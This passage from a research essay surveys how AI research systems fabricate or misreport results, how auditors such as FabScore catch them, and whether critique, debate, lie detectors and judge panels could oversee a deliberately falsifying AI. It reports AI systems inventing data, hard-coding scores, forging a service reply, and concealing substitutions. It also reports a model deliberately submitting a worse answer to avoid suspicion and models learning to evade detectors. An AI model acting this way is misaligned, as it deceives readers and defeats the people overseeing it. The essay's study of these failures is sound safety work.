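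Most of this problem is easy to solve. None of these models could search the web, and a journal can look up a paper in the Retraction Watch database without using AI. The results matter more for people who ask a chatbot to summarise a field, and for systems that review papers from memory, because a new manuscript may rely on retracted work that the system still treats as valid.

### What newer models can do

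There is much less evidence about the models of 2026. One benchmark, *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), includes a single task in which an AI agent reviews a manuscript and also receives the data. The data had been carelessly invented, and every result ended in the same decimal digits. Of all the combinations of model and software tested, only Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, Anthropic's software for coding agents, noticed this. Opus 4.7 missed it when it ran in a different agent. So whether an AI catches a fabrication can depend on the software around it as well as the model.

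The benchmark's creators call the pattern highly obvious to a human reader, but it would have been worth testing that claim on people. The pattern might be obvious to someone who looked, though the readers of the stem-cell paper missed nearly all of that paper's contradictions.

Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Tampered ML*, measured a related skill with newer models. They took descriptions of real machine-learning experiments and introduced one serious methodological flaw into a copy of each, usually by changing about 2% of the text. The model saw each pair in both orders and got credit only if it picked the sounder version both times. Claude Opus 5 did this for 77.9% of the 1,858 pairs, where guessing would give 25%. This probably understates its ability, because the researchers had removed many of the easy pairs, and people who checked a sample of the pairs judged about 14%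 of them invalid.

The mistakes are more relevant to fabrication than the score. Models sometimes preferred the flawed version because it gave more detail, disclosed a problem or followed common practice. These are normally good signs in a paper, but a fabricator can easily add them. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* also cites research in which rewording a paper, without changing its content, altered the scores AI reviewers gave it. Better models may therefore still be open to the kind of persuasion that worked in *BadScientist*, though nobody seems to have repeated that experiment with them.

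No one seems to have given human reviewers and a 2026 model the same invented papers, either. A good test would include real and invented studies, some of each written up by people and some by AI, to fill all four boxes of the table above. It would also keep the fakes rare and not tell the human reviewers or the model how many there were, since reviewers who expect one fake in four will read differently from those at a journal. Recruiting people shouldn't be the obstacle, since 217 researchers in Vienna agreed to review an extra abstract even though they knew it would be fake.

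## Can an AI auditor catch results that an AI research system made up?

The AI reviewers that accepted invented papers in *BadScientist* saw only the text. AI auditors also see code, data and logs, where AI research systems often leave plain evidence of fabrication. One submission to Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers with an AI as the main author, reported that its method beat its rivals by 15–30% on real datasets. But its code made no such comparison and contained hard-coded scores for the method, next to a comment about "creating synthetic data".

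### How AI systems end up with results they never obtained

An AI research system normally has to produce a paper even if something goes wrong during the run. Chen and colleagues audited 144 AI-written papers with their tool FabScore and had a language model sort the fabrications by cause. If a system can't find a dataset, it may generate mock data and describe them as real, which accounted for 65% of the fabrications involving data. If part of an experiment is too hard to program, the system may use a fixed or random number instead, which was the most common cause overall. The paper may also contradict the system's own records. In one case from FARS, the results file recorded a difference of 2.2 percentage points, but the paper reported about 10.

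Such substitutions can produce implausibly high scores. Luo and colleagues gave two research systems a classification task in which they had secretly mislabelled 20% or 30% of the test examples, so a program that used the supplied data should not score much above 80% or 70%. In four of 20 runs, one of the systems, The AI Scientist v2, reported at least 97%. It had used only part of the data or made its own, and its papers did not always mention this.

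A system can also mislead readers by reporting only its luckiest experiment. Luo and colleagues took sets of five experiments and swapped the test results so that the experiment with the worst training results had the best test result. The AI Scientist v2 picked that experiment in 49% of trials after the swap and never before it.

Language models also describe calculations that never happened. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) searched models' answers for statements that a program had run and returned a result. Two experts compared ten suspicious answers with the code and its real output, and agreed that the model had invented the run in all ten. The search looked for particular phrases, so it probably missed other invented runs.

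### Deception or shortcut?

Much of this behaviour looks more like a shortcut than an attempt to deceive. In one run, Agent Laboratory, the other system that Luo and colleagues tested, replaced the real data with synthetic data. The reason recorded in its log was faster training or prototyping, but the paper it produced did not mention the substitution.

In *SciIntegrity-Bench*, Yang, Liu and Xu (2026) tested whether pressure to finish affects whether models make up results. They gave seven models tasks that nobody could complete honestly, including three with an empty or nearly empty data file, and ran each of these three times per model. One set of instructions forbade the model to stop, ask questions or report failure, and the other left this out.

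| | With pressure to finish | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Finished the report with invented data | 36 of 63 runs | 35 of 63 runs |
| Did so without telling the reader | 13 of 63 runs | 2 of 63 runs |

The models invented data equally often under both sets of instructions, but they hid it much more often under pressure. This suggests that they invent data because they tend to finish the task no matter what, and that developers cause much of the concealment by telling them that failure is not an option. If so, developers could prevent much of the concealment by rewriting the instructions. However, the models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may behave differently.

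Some cases are harder to excuse. One model, Kimi 2.5 Pro, identified a sudden, physically impossible jump in a series of flame speeds, then presented it as evidence of two kinds of combustion. Another model, Qwen3.5, could not access an outside service it was supposed to use, so it wrote a fake reply from the service, complete with a message number and usage statistics. We would call that forgery if a person did it, but the convincing detail is weak evidence of intent because a language model that imitates a reply will fill in all the usual fields.

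A made-up result misleads the reader whether or not the fabrication was deliberate. For example, Claude 4.6 Sonnet received a file of sensor readings that had column headings but no rows. It reported loading 2,400 rows and drew up a maintenance schedule for four machines that did not appear in the file. Disclosure doesn't always help. Yang and colleagues found that agents often admitted a problem in a limitations section but left their tables and recommendations unchanged.

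Motive matters more to an auditor because a system that falsifies results deliberately might also remove the evidence from its files, while one that takes shortcuts has no particular reason to.

### How FabScore checks a paper

FabScore uses a coding agent, an AI model that can read files and run programs, in four stages. One of its published cases, another submission to Agents4Science, illustrates the stages.

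In the first stage, the agent lists every numerical result in the paper's tables and results section, along with the figures, and treats each as a separate claim. One claim was that a method called BiCA succeeded 85.5% of the time, give or take 4.5 points.

In the second stage, the agent reads the code and any saved output and looks for contradictions. The paper defined success as reaching a goal within a limited number of steps, but the code never counted successes. It set the success rate to 0.85 and added random noise, which made the number look like a measurement.

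In the third stage, the agent runs the code to check any claim that reading the files didn't settle. In the fourth, it gives each claim one of six verdicts. It classified BiCA's success rate as an "experiment fabrication".

| Verdict | Meaning | Share of 6,978 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | the code or its output supports the claim | 50.0% |
| Data fabrication | the code uses different data from those in the paper | 1.4% |
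| Experiment fabrication | the code follows a different procedure from the one in the paper | 16.8% |
| Result fabrication | the logs or a new run give a different result | 3.0% |
| No code files | nothing in the files could have produced the claim | 28.8%, together with the next row |
| Insufficient evidence | the files are too incomplete to decide | |

The agent records only the earliest fault in a claim, so it would label a wrong procedure applied to mock data as data fabrication.

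The three kinds of fabrication add up to 21.2% of claims, but Chen and colleagues define fabrication very broadly. By their breakdown of causes, about a fifth of the fabricated claims came from wrong formulas or bugs, which would usually count as honest errors in a human's paper. About 40% of the fabricated claims came from mock data or made-up values, so roughly 8% of all claims clearly fit the narrower meaning of fabrication, which is reporting results that nobody obtained.

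| Source of papers | Papers | With at least one fabrication | Claims fabricated | Claims unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist (2024) | 30 | 43.3% | 13.9% | 3.6% |
| MLR-Agent (2025) | 30 | 50.0% | 50.9% | 7.4% |
| Agents4Science, accepted (2025) | 27 | 59.3% | 11.7% | 68.5% |
| Agents4Science, rejected (2025) | 27 | 81.5% | 53.6% | 16.5% |
| FARS (2026) | 30 | 10.0% | 0.4% | 1.7% |

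FabScore labeled 11.7% of the claims in accepted Agents4Science papers as fabricated, compared with 53.6% in rejected ones. But more than two-thirds of the claims in the accepted papers couldn't be checked. Among the claims FabScore could check, the gap was much smaller, with 37% fabricated in accepted papers and 64% in rejected ones.

FARS, the newest system, did far better than the others. Chen and colleagues think better models and a more elaborate team of agents may explain this. FARS also left enough files for FabScore to verify nearly 98% of its claims, so missing evidence can't account for its low rate.

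### What FabScore may have missed

Six AI researchers checked FabScore's detections in 30 of the papers, with two checking each paper. They confirmed 142 of the 144 detections, a precision of 98.6%, but did not measure what share of fabrications FabScore missed.

The same check suggests that FabScore may miss many fabrications. The 144 detections came from the version that uses Claude Code. When Chen and colleagues used OpenAI's Codex instead, FabScore made 337 detections in the same papers, and the researchers confirmed 270 of them. If both versions divided the papers into claims in the same way, the Claude version caught at most 142 of 270 fabrications, or 53%.

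Chen and colleagues used the Claude version for the full audit because it raised fewer false alarms, which is sensible if the audit might lead to a public accusation. A laboratory that audits its own research system might prefer Codex, because the laboratory can investigate 67 false alarms to catch another 128 fabrications without harming any author's reputation.

FabScore detected 1,027 fabricated claims in the papers at Agents4Science, and the conference's AI reviewers raised concerns about only 13.8% of them. The reviewers questioned about half of the data fabrications but only a tenth of the experiment fabrications, which are hard to spot without reading the code. When they did find a problem, it was usually because the paper contradicted itself.

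This comparison favours FabScore because it counts only fabrications that FabScore had detected. The AI reviews may have raised valid doubts about other claims. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the difference comes from having the code.

### The same auditor with and without the files

Luo and colleagues changed only the auditor's access, so their comparison gives a better idea of how much the files help. The model was right 51% of the time from the paper alone and 74% with the logs and code, where guessing would be right half the time. The gain depended on the type of flaw.

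| Flaw | Accuracy from the paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing unsuitable benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Training on the test data | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Choosing misleading measures of success | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Reporting only the best result | 53.5% | 70.0% |

The study's design probably exaggerates part of the gain from access to code and logs. On their own, the research systems rarely or never trained on test data, so Luo and colleagues planted this flaw by editing the code and logs. If they left the paper unchanged, it contained no trace of the flaw, and an auditor who saw only the paper could do no better than guess. They apparently didn't need to plant flaws of the first and last kinds, and accuracy on those still rose by about 15 points. Access therefore helps a lot, though perhaps less than the 23-point average suggests.

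Luo and colleagues added logs and code together, so these figures don't separate the effect of logs from that of code. The survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes automated verifiers that used execution logs to catch nearly all planted execution failures but caught fewer mismatches between papers and code. Logs may therefore be most useful for finding experiments that crashed or never ran.

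Even with all the files, the model's false positive rate was 30%, so at a journal where 2% of papers are flawed, only about 5% of its flags would be correct. But flaws are far more common in AI-written papers. Among accepted Agents4Science papers, 59% contained a fabrication, and if AI-written papers were flawed at that rate, 79% of the flags would be correct. An auditor that is too inaccurate for ordinary journals can therefore still be useful for supervising AI research systems.

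### Experiments that run but do not test the claim

Some experiments produce real numbers that don't test the claim. *Beyond Execution* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that tried to reproduce research on U-Net, a neural network for analysing images. The agent ran the experiment on too small a scale, where simpler networks did better, so it reached the opposite of the original conclusion. Because the code worked and the results were real, FabScore might verify every number in such a paper.

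Yu and colleagues built ABE-Ralph to catch this sort of problem when AI agents reproduce published work. Before an agent starts, ABE-Ralph turns the original paper into a contract that lists the required components, the data, the comparisons and the measures of success. It can also set a minimum dataset size so that the agent can't quietly shrink the dataset to save time.

ABE-Ralph then makes three checks. The numerical check compares the results with the original ones and tests whether the method still beats its rivals. The structural check analyses the code for missing required components. The logical check compares the code and logs with the claim the experiment was supposed to test.

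Of 30 reproductions, 17 had at least one of five faults.

| Fault | Runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping early but claiming a full test | 16 | the agent tested one of three required settings |
| Changing the set-up without saying so | 6 | a download failed, so the agent trained a model from scratch instead of using the published one |
| Replacing the method | 5 | the agent replaced a text generator with a program that looked up matching text |
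| Working on too small a scale | 4 | the U-Net experiment |
| Giving results the wrong labels | 2 | the numbers were correct, but the file used unexpected names |

The last fault is only a filing mistake. The count of 17 could also be too high or too low, because it comes from ABE-Ralph's own checks rather than from independent judges.

Yu and colleagues switched off one check at a time to see how much each improved the reproductions, which they scored out of 100. The average score fell from 44.2 by 5.5 points without the logical check, but by only 0.7 without the numerical check. The numerical check's small effect makes sense, because a program that looks up the answers can produce the expected numbers.

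ABE-Ralph's contract depends on having an original paper to copy, so for new research, someone who knows the field has to decide what a valid experiment would need.

### What the newest agents get wrong

For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists, nearly all current or former staff of US national laboratories, to propose follow-ups to their own papers and set conditions that a good follow-up would have to meet. Nine AI agents attempted each of the 15 follow-ups. GPT-6 Astra then judged the agents' papers with access to the code and logs.

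None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 (84%) failed the integrity check, although the agents' instructions described what it would cover. GPT-6 Astra passed the check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four. The other six agents failed it on every paper. A single fault was enough to fail a paper, so the failure rate doesn't mean that most of the results were false.

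GPT-6 Astra was also judging its own papers. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, had Claude Opus 5.5 judge 30 of the submissions again. It passed 12 and the original judge passed six, but both rated the OpenAI agents' papers as the cleanest. So favouritism probably doesn't explain the ranking, though the share of papers that pass depends heavily on the judge.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues then checked 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand and found 53 that the agents' files did not support. Of these, 47 did appear in the files but described something else. One paper credited its new method with a score that the older method had achieved. Another reported a "multiplier" of 1.57, which in the files was a time in seconds. Only six numbers were missing from the files altogether, and the agents may have calculated some of those without saving them.

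These are closer to falsification or honest error than to fabrication, because the experiments took place. The original judge found hard-coded values in only 1% of the cases where it checked for them. Newer agents may therefore invent fewer results than the agents in FabScore's sample, but the tasks were too different to be sure.

A number taken from the wrong experiment is hard to detect because an auditor who searches the files for it will find it. In the test by Alfaqeeh and colleagues, such a search accepted about nine in ten of the unsupported numbers. They wrote a program that also compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels in the file, and checks that slightly different numbers would not match equally well. Of the 85 results the program certified, 78 were correctly reported.

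In the final test, 19 of the 31 results that the program did not certify were correct, so a journal that treated "not verified" as "false" would make more wrong accusations than right ones. For the same reason, the 28.8% of claims that FabScore reports as unverifiable should not be assumed to be false.

### People with the same files

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the instructions and extracts that the human checkers had used. It accepted 95% of the correctly reported numbers, but also 19 of the 53 unsupported ones. It agreed with the main human checker on about 87% of the numbers. A second person agreed with the main checker on 98% of a smaller sample, though agreement was lower before the main checker revised four answers that broke the written rules. The human checkers could also open other files, which Claude could not.

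*ReproBridge* (2026) compared two AI auditors with human reviewers on 818 attempts by AI agents to reproduce published results. The reported percentages imply that the human reviewers judged 39 attempts invalid. Codex caught 31 of these and Claude caught 24, and each wrongly flagged only four valid attempts. Their false positive rate was much lower than in the study by Luo and colleagues, but the 818 attempts covered only eight papers.

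Both studies treated the human answers as correct. An AI auditor would therefore have lost points for noticing something the people had missed, so neither study could have shown that AI was better.

A competition between people and AI would be more informative. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) describes a 2025 competition in which Brodeur and colleagues compared human teams, human teams with AI help, and teams led by AI. The AI-led teams were much worse at finding errors in social scientists' code and data. That result is now old, and nobody seems to have repeated the competition with current models and fabrications planted in the files.

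### Should journals require logs and code?

Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require complete logs and code for every AI-generated paper, and audit them. AI research systems already produce these files automatically, so providing them should be less of a burden than it would be for human researchers. The rule would also remove an incentive to hide evidence. At present, if a system saves nothing, its claims count as "unverifiable", which sounds better than "fabricated".

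Good records mainly make claims easier to check. In *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a research system that links each claim to its evidence. They found that 3.6% to 16.7% of the system's claims were contradicted or impossible to verify. The three systems they compared it with did worse, mostly because more of their claims were impossible to verify.

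Reading the files takes much less time than doing the research. The agents in *Into the Unknown* took 1,943 hours to produce their 135 papers, and the judge took 63 hours to evaluate them, about 28 minutes per paper. But Alfaqeeh and colleagues couldn't finish checking 33 of the submissions, mostly because the files were too large. Repeating the experiments takes far more resources. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes audits at the 2026 MLSys conference in which an AI agent sometimes read the authors' training logs without repeating the training.

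Auditors make mistakes too. In a similar project at ICML 2026, the organisers publicly withdrew a claim that a paper's result was wrong after finding that the audit had compared running times in different units. Before acting on an audit, journals would therefore have to let authors respond. At both conferences, authors used the findings to correct or clarify their work.

A more serious objection is that logs can be edited to match a false result. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) took 74 small scientific calculations, each with its code, log, results file and report, and planted a fault in a copy of each. In 49 copies, the files were inconsistent with each other. In the other 25, Dong wrote the same wrong number into the log, the results file and the report.

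| | Files disagree (49) | Same false number everywhere (25) | Unaltered (74) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that traces numbers to their source | 49 flagged | 0 flagged | 0 flagged |
| AI auditor, after four readings | 49 flagged | 23 flagged | 12 flagged |

The AI auditor caught most of the consistent fakes by working out from the code what the answer should have been. In one case, the calculation gives 1, but all the files had 1,000. Editing the log is therefore not enough to fool an auditor who can redo the calculation. Eight of the auditor's 12 flags on unaltered items were also right, because Dong had overlooked real defects in them. But the test problems were small, and no model can work out what a week of training would produce just by reading the code. For a long experiment, the auditor would have to rerun the code or get the log from a computer that the research system could not alter.

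Requiring logs and code would help least with laboratory and hospital studies, where the code analyses the measurements but doesn't show that anyone made them. Suppose whoever invented the nausea trial generated eighty patients in a separate program, deleted it, and submitted the spreadsheet with genuine code for the statistics. The code would reproduce every number in the paper, and FabScore would probably mark them all as verified.

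## Would AI oversight work against an AI that falsifies results on purpose?

The AI research systems that FabScore audited mostly took shortcuts and left the evidence in their files. A system aiming to get false results past an audit would try to leave no evidence. Early signs suggest that models can act this way. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a case from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos. A model had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

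Few researchers have tested oversight against deliberately falsified research, so most of the evidence comes from experiments on hidden errors, biased judges and models that lie. In one direct test, *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) found that the best AI auditors did at least as well as individual people, but that both missed much of the tampering.

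The argument for optimism about AI oversight has three premises. Each is partly true, but a deliberate falsifier can weaken all of them. The first is that checking a result is easier than producing it, so a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger author. The second is that a false record must be consistent throughout, so a single slip exposes it. The third is that AI overseers are fast and cheap, so they can check everything many times.

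### Is checking easier than faking?

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) explain in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* that methods for supervising strong AI with weaker AI generally assume that criticising an answer is easier than producing it. This is often true of honest research, and the AI judge in *Into the Unknown* needed far less time per paper than the agents that did the work.

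A falsifier doesn't do the research, so we should compare the time it takes to check a result with the time it takes to fake it. A program can invent data for the eighty patients in the nausea trial in seconds, whereas repeating the trial would take years. Even when someone can repeat a computer experiment in an hour, inventing the result is quicker.

Overseers also miss many flaws that nobody is defending. When Ebadian and colleagues asked models to pick the sounder of two experiment designs, some were easily swayed by the order of the designs. Claude Opus 4.6 was right about 66% of the time overall, but right in both orders for only 43% of pairs. When it was right in only one order, its explanation named the planted flaw 92% of the time. So it could often recognise a flaw in one order but still choose the flawed design in the other. An author who decides how to present the evidence could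 exploit this.

A more capable author may also hide flaws better. *FLAWS* (2025) tested whether models could find errors that other models had inserted into scientific papers. Even with ten guesses per paper, the best model found 39.1% of them, and errors inserted by GPT-5 were generally harder to find than those inserted by Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models are old, and some of the inserted errors may not have been valid. But *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites earlier research that similarly found that larger models were better critics but produced work that was harder to criticise. Progress in AI therefore helps both the overseer and the falsifier, and we can't assume it helps the overseer more.

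### Does a false record give itself away?

People who invent results by hand have to keep track of every number, and they make mistakes. A program can generate raw data as easily as a summary and keep the two consistent. A language model can also write a matching methods section, lab notebook and execution log. It can then run the usual forensic checks on its own files and fix any problems that turn up.

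Making the files agree does not always hide a fabrication. Dong's AI auditor caught most of the consistent fakes by working out the right answer from the code. That only works when the answer follows from something the auditor can see, and how nauseous a patient felt can't be calculated.

An overseer can detect a false record by checking it against records that its author doesn't control. Critics exposed Surgisphere's numbers partly by comparing them with public counts of covid-19 patients. Similarly, if an AI research system claimed a week of computing that it never did, the data centre would have no record of it. The case for AI oversight is therefore stronger if the author can't write all the records, or at least can't predict which outside records the overseer will use.

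An AI system can falsify results without inventing any numbers. If it runs twenty experiments and reports only the best one, every number in the paper is real and matches its log. To detect this, an overseer would need evidence of the other nineteen runs, which the system can leave out if it chooses which files to submit.

### How much do extra checks add?

Suppose each AI auditor catches 30% of falsified papers. If ten auditors worked independently and every falsified paper were equally hard to catch, 97% of them would be caught by at least one auditor. But if each auditor also wrongly flagged 5% of honest papers, the ten together would flag 40% of honest papers.

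In practice, AI auditors are not independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had language models choose the better of two answers and compared their choices with trusted labels. They measured how strongly the judges' errors were correlated, then calculated how many independent judges would provide the same amount of information:

effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

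where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. For a panel of ten judges built from small open models, r was 0.21, so the ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, r was 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.4. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but they all made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have by chance. The models came from different companies, so buying a second opinion from a competitor may not help much.

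The effective number measures how much independent information a panel has, not how often its majority is right. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8, but the three leading models from different companies still had the most accurate majority vote on that test. An editor should therefore not add weak judges just for variety.

Human judgements seem to be more independent of one another than those of AI models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, whereas the correlation for human forecasters is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. Forecasting is a different task from auditing, but if the same pattern holds, a human auditor who is less accurate than the AI may still be worth adding.

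Running the same model repeatedly can turn up new errors. In tests by Son and colleagues, models rarely found the same errors across eight runs. An overseer therefore can't conclude much from one run that finds no errors.

The author and the overseer can also share blind spots. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. Every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, one Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate. The researchers also found that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models became more capable.

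An overseer's blind spots matter more if the author is dishonest. Honest mistakes will sometimes fall into them by chance, but a falsifier can look for them. If the overseer is a copy of the author or a closely related model, the author can test a false result on itself first.

### AI critique

Researchers have proposed several methods to help a weak judge supervise a stronger AI. In one, AI critique, a model points out flaws in the work for a human judge to check. For a suspicious trial, the critic might point to a block of repeated rows in the spreadsheet, so the judge can check those rows instead of searching all 4,000 cells. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes an early experiment in which people who saw AI critiques found about 50% more flaws in summaries than they found alone.

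The critic has to identify the actual flaw, because the judge can't check a warning that a paper merely looks wrong. Such a warning is little better than o3's suspicions about real papers in *BadScientist*. Recchia and colleagues built five datasets to test whether models can identify flaws, covering medicine, mathematics and science, programming, law and surgery, and Lojban, an invented language with strict grammar. Experts validated the solutions and marked or described the errors. Models had to judge whether a solution was flawed and then explain what was wrong with it.

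Being good at recognising flawed answers didn't guarantee being good at identifying the error. On difficult science questions, GPT-4o recognised flawed solutions about as well as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, but was much worse at identifying the first error. Clinicians working alone did worse than almost all the models on a set of hard medical answers. They judged 58% of the answers correctly and identified the recorded problem in 34% of the flawed ones.

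Both people and models did especially badly when an explanation reached the right conclusion for the wrong reason. Programmers identified the recorded flaw in 26% of these cases, compared with 60% when the conclusion was also wrong. The programmers may have disagreed about what counted as the flaw. But if the difficulty is real, it would help someone who fabricates evidence for a true claim, because other knowledge of the subject wouldn't contradict the result.

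The models in this test are from early 2025 or before, and newer ones would probably do better. Recchia and colleagues warn that the errors in their test may differ from those a deceptive model would make. Experts rewrote many of the flawed science solutions to fool non-experts, but nobody trained a model to get false solutions past a particular overseer.

How much a critique helps also depends on how the judge uses it. Elasky and colleagues had a strong model solve programming problems or logic puzzles. A critic then agreed or disagreed with the answer, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. Adding the critic helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was clearly better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised the critic's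 objections without verifying them.

One independent critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. Journals could therefore get most of the benefit with little effort. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but it makes sense that an overseer who takes a critic's word for something learns little.

### Debate

In debate, two models argue opposite sides before a weaker or less informed judge. For the nausea trial, one would argue that the patients were real and the other that somebody had invented them. Supporters hope that lies are harder to defend than the truth when a capable opponent is looking for weaknesses.

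Khan and colleagues tested this in 2024 with questions about science-fiction stories. Two copies of a model debated for three rounds, each defending one of two possible answers. They could read the story, but the judge could not.

| | Human judges | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 60% correct | 48% correct |
| One model arguing for an assigned answer | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

When the researchers selected more persuasive arguments, AI judges became more accurate in debates but less accurate when they heard from a single adviser. Reading an AI-written paper with no opponent to challenge it is closer to hearing from a single adviser. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that people often have to decide whether to accept one model's answer without hearing from an opponent. It adds that in earlier experiments with human advisers, many of the judges'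 errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

Khan's experiment also used a program that searched the story for the exact words of each debater's quotations and marked each quotation as verified or unverified. The judge was told to trust only verified quotations. In a separate test with an AI judge, accuracy fell when the debaters could argue but not quote, and was highest when they could only quote. Khan and colleagues warn that without such a tool, a debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was right.

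Debate needs some evidence that neither side can invent. In Khan's experiment, this was the story, which neither debater had written. In a debate about a falsified study, the quotation tool might search the author's spreadsheet. It would then verify that a blood pressure of 142 was in the file, but not that anyone had measured it. A debate about whether the patients existed would need the hospital's records or another source that the author could not alter.

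Newer results give more reason to keep people involved. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people and several AI judges on little-known scientific and technological topics. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised the share of people who chose the true statement from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single adviser didn't help. The task was hard because about half of the participants started with a false belief about the topic, but 57.6% is still not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

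In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. Adding more AI judges didn't significantly improve the group's accuracy. When copies of the same model discussed a debate, those in the minority switched answers more often when they were right than when they were wrong. Among human judges, a vote weighted by confidence worked best, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

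Elasky and colleagues also mention a comparison of four oversight games. Debate gave the weaker side its best chance, but its chances fell in every game as the overseen system became stronger.

### Training can teach honesty or concealment

If developers train an AI on its overseer's verdicts, the AI learns to produce whatever gets past the overseer. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems and rewarded it when a weaker Gemini model accepted its answer. As training went on, the weaker model accepted more of its answers even though fewer were right.

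Adding a critic that argued against each answer largely prevented this. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic, and held up through further training. A version trained with the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed almost half of the gap.

The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early runs with no word limit, its objections grew longer until it won almost every time. Limiting it to 150 words fixed the problem, but left it less room to explain complicated flaws. In research oversight, a critic that learned to exploit its judge would produce persuasive accusations against honest authors. Mathematics is also a relatively favourable case for debate, since a judge can check an argument by following its steps, without evidence from a hospital or laboratory.

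Training against a lie detector carries a similar risk. For Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, the detector was a program that looked for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. Their scoring gave 2 points for a lie that the detector missed, 1 for the truth and −1 for a lie that it caught. If the detector catches a share s of lies, the average lie earns

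2 × (1 − s) − s = 2 − 3s

so lying pays on average only if the detector catches fewer than a third of lies. But a model that tries many different answers can discover which kinds of lie the detector misses, and those still earn 2 points each.

The results depended on the training method. When the model generated and tried out its own answers, in some runs it ended up deceptive more than 85% of the time. It became honest if the detector was sensitive enough, or if training kept it close enough to its original behaviour. When it learned only from a fixed set of example answers, deception stayed below 25% at realistic levels of sensitivity. Cundy and Gleave used small models, mostly with 8 billion parameters, and a much more capable model might find more ways to evade a detector.

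An AI research system would face similar incentives if its developer trained it on an auditor's verdicts. A more sensitive auditor would catch more false results, and training on its verdicts would be less likely to teach the system to hide them.

A model that has become more honest in training may only have learned what its grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in training, before any safety training. They trained copies of each version on invented documents, which taught some copies that the grader rewarded honesty and others that it rewarded finishing the task. The copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to be honest with a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task.

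| | Believed the grader rewarded honesty | Believed it rewarded finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version broke the promise | 24% | 40% |
| Later version broke the promise | 9% | 87% |

If an overseer had tested only the later copy that expected a reward for honesty, that copy would have looked the most trustworthy of the four. A good test record may reflect a model's expectations about what testers want more than its behaviour when it expects no checks. These versions of o3 never had the safety training that released models receive, and the trend was clearer on some tasks than on others. Still, the result is a reason not to rely only on tests that the model can recognise.

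### Safeguards that don't rely on the overseer's judgement

The developer can keep records that the AI research system cannot add to or change. For a computer experiment, a separate machine could log every command, file and result as it appears, including those from failed and abandoned runs. The log would expose reported results that never came from a run and show how many experiments the system tried before reporting one. Logging has to start before the research does, or the system could do some of its work unrecorded.

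Hospital and laboratory studies need records from people with no stake in the result. A hospital could confirm how many patients had surgery, and its pharmacy could confirm how much of the drug it handed out. These records can't prove that every nausea score is right, but several departments would have to cooperate to invent eighty patients.

Repeating an experiment independently avoids the question of whether the original files are genuine. The person or system repeating it should write new code, since reusing the author's code would reproduce its faults. An AI doing this should preferably not be a copy of the author, because a copy could share the author's blind spots or reasons for falsifying the result. If the new result differs, someone still has to find out why, but nobody needs to rely on the original in the meantime.

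Repeating every experiment would cost about as much as the original research, so a developer could instead repeat a random 10% of an AI research system's experiments, chosen so that the system can't predict them. If the system has falsified twenty results, there is an 88% chance that the developer will repeat at least one of them. If it has falsified only one, the chance is 10%. Random checks are therefore good at catching frequent falsification but can easily miss a single case, so the developer should always repeat the few experiments on which an important decision depends.

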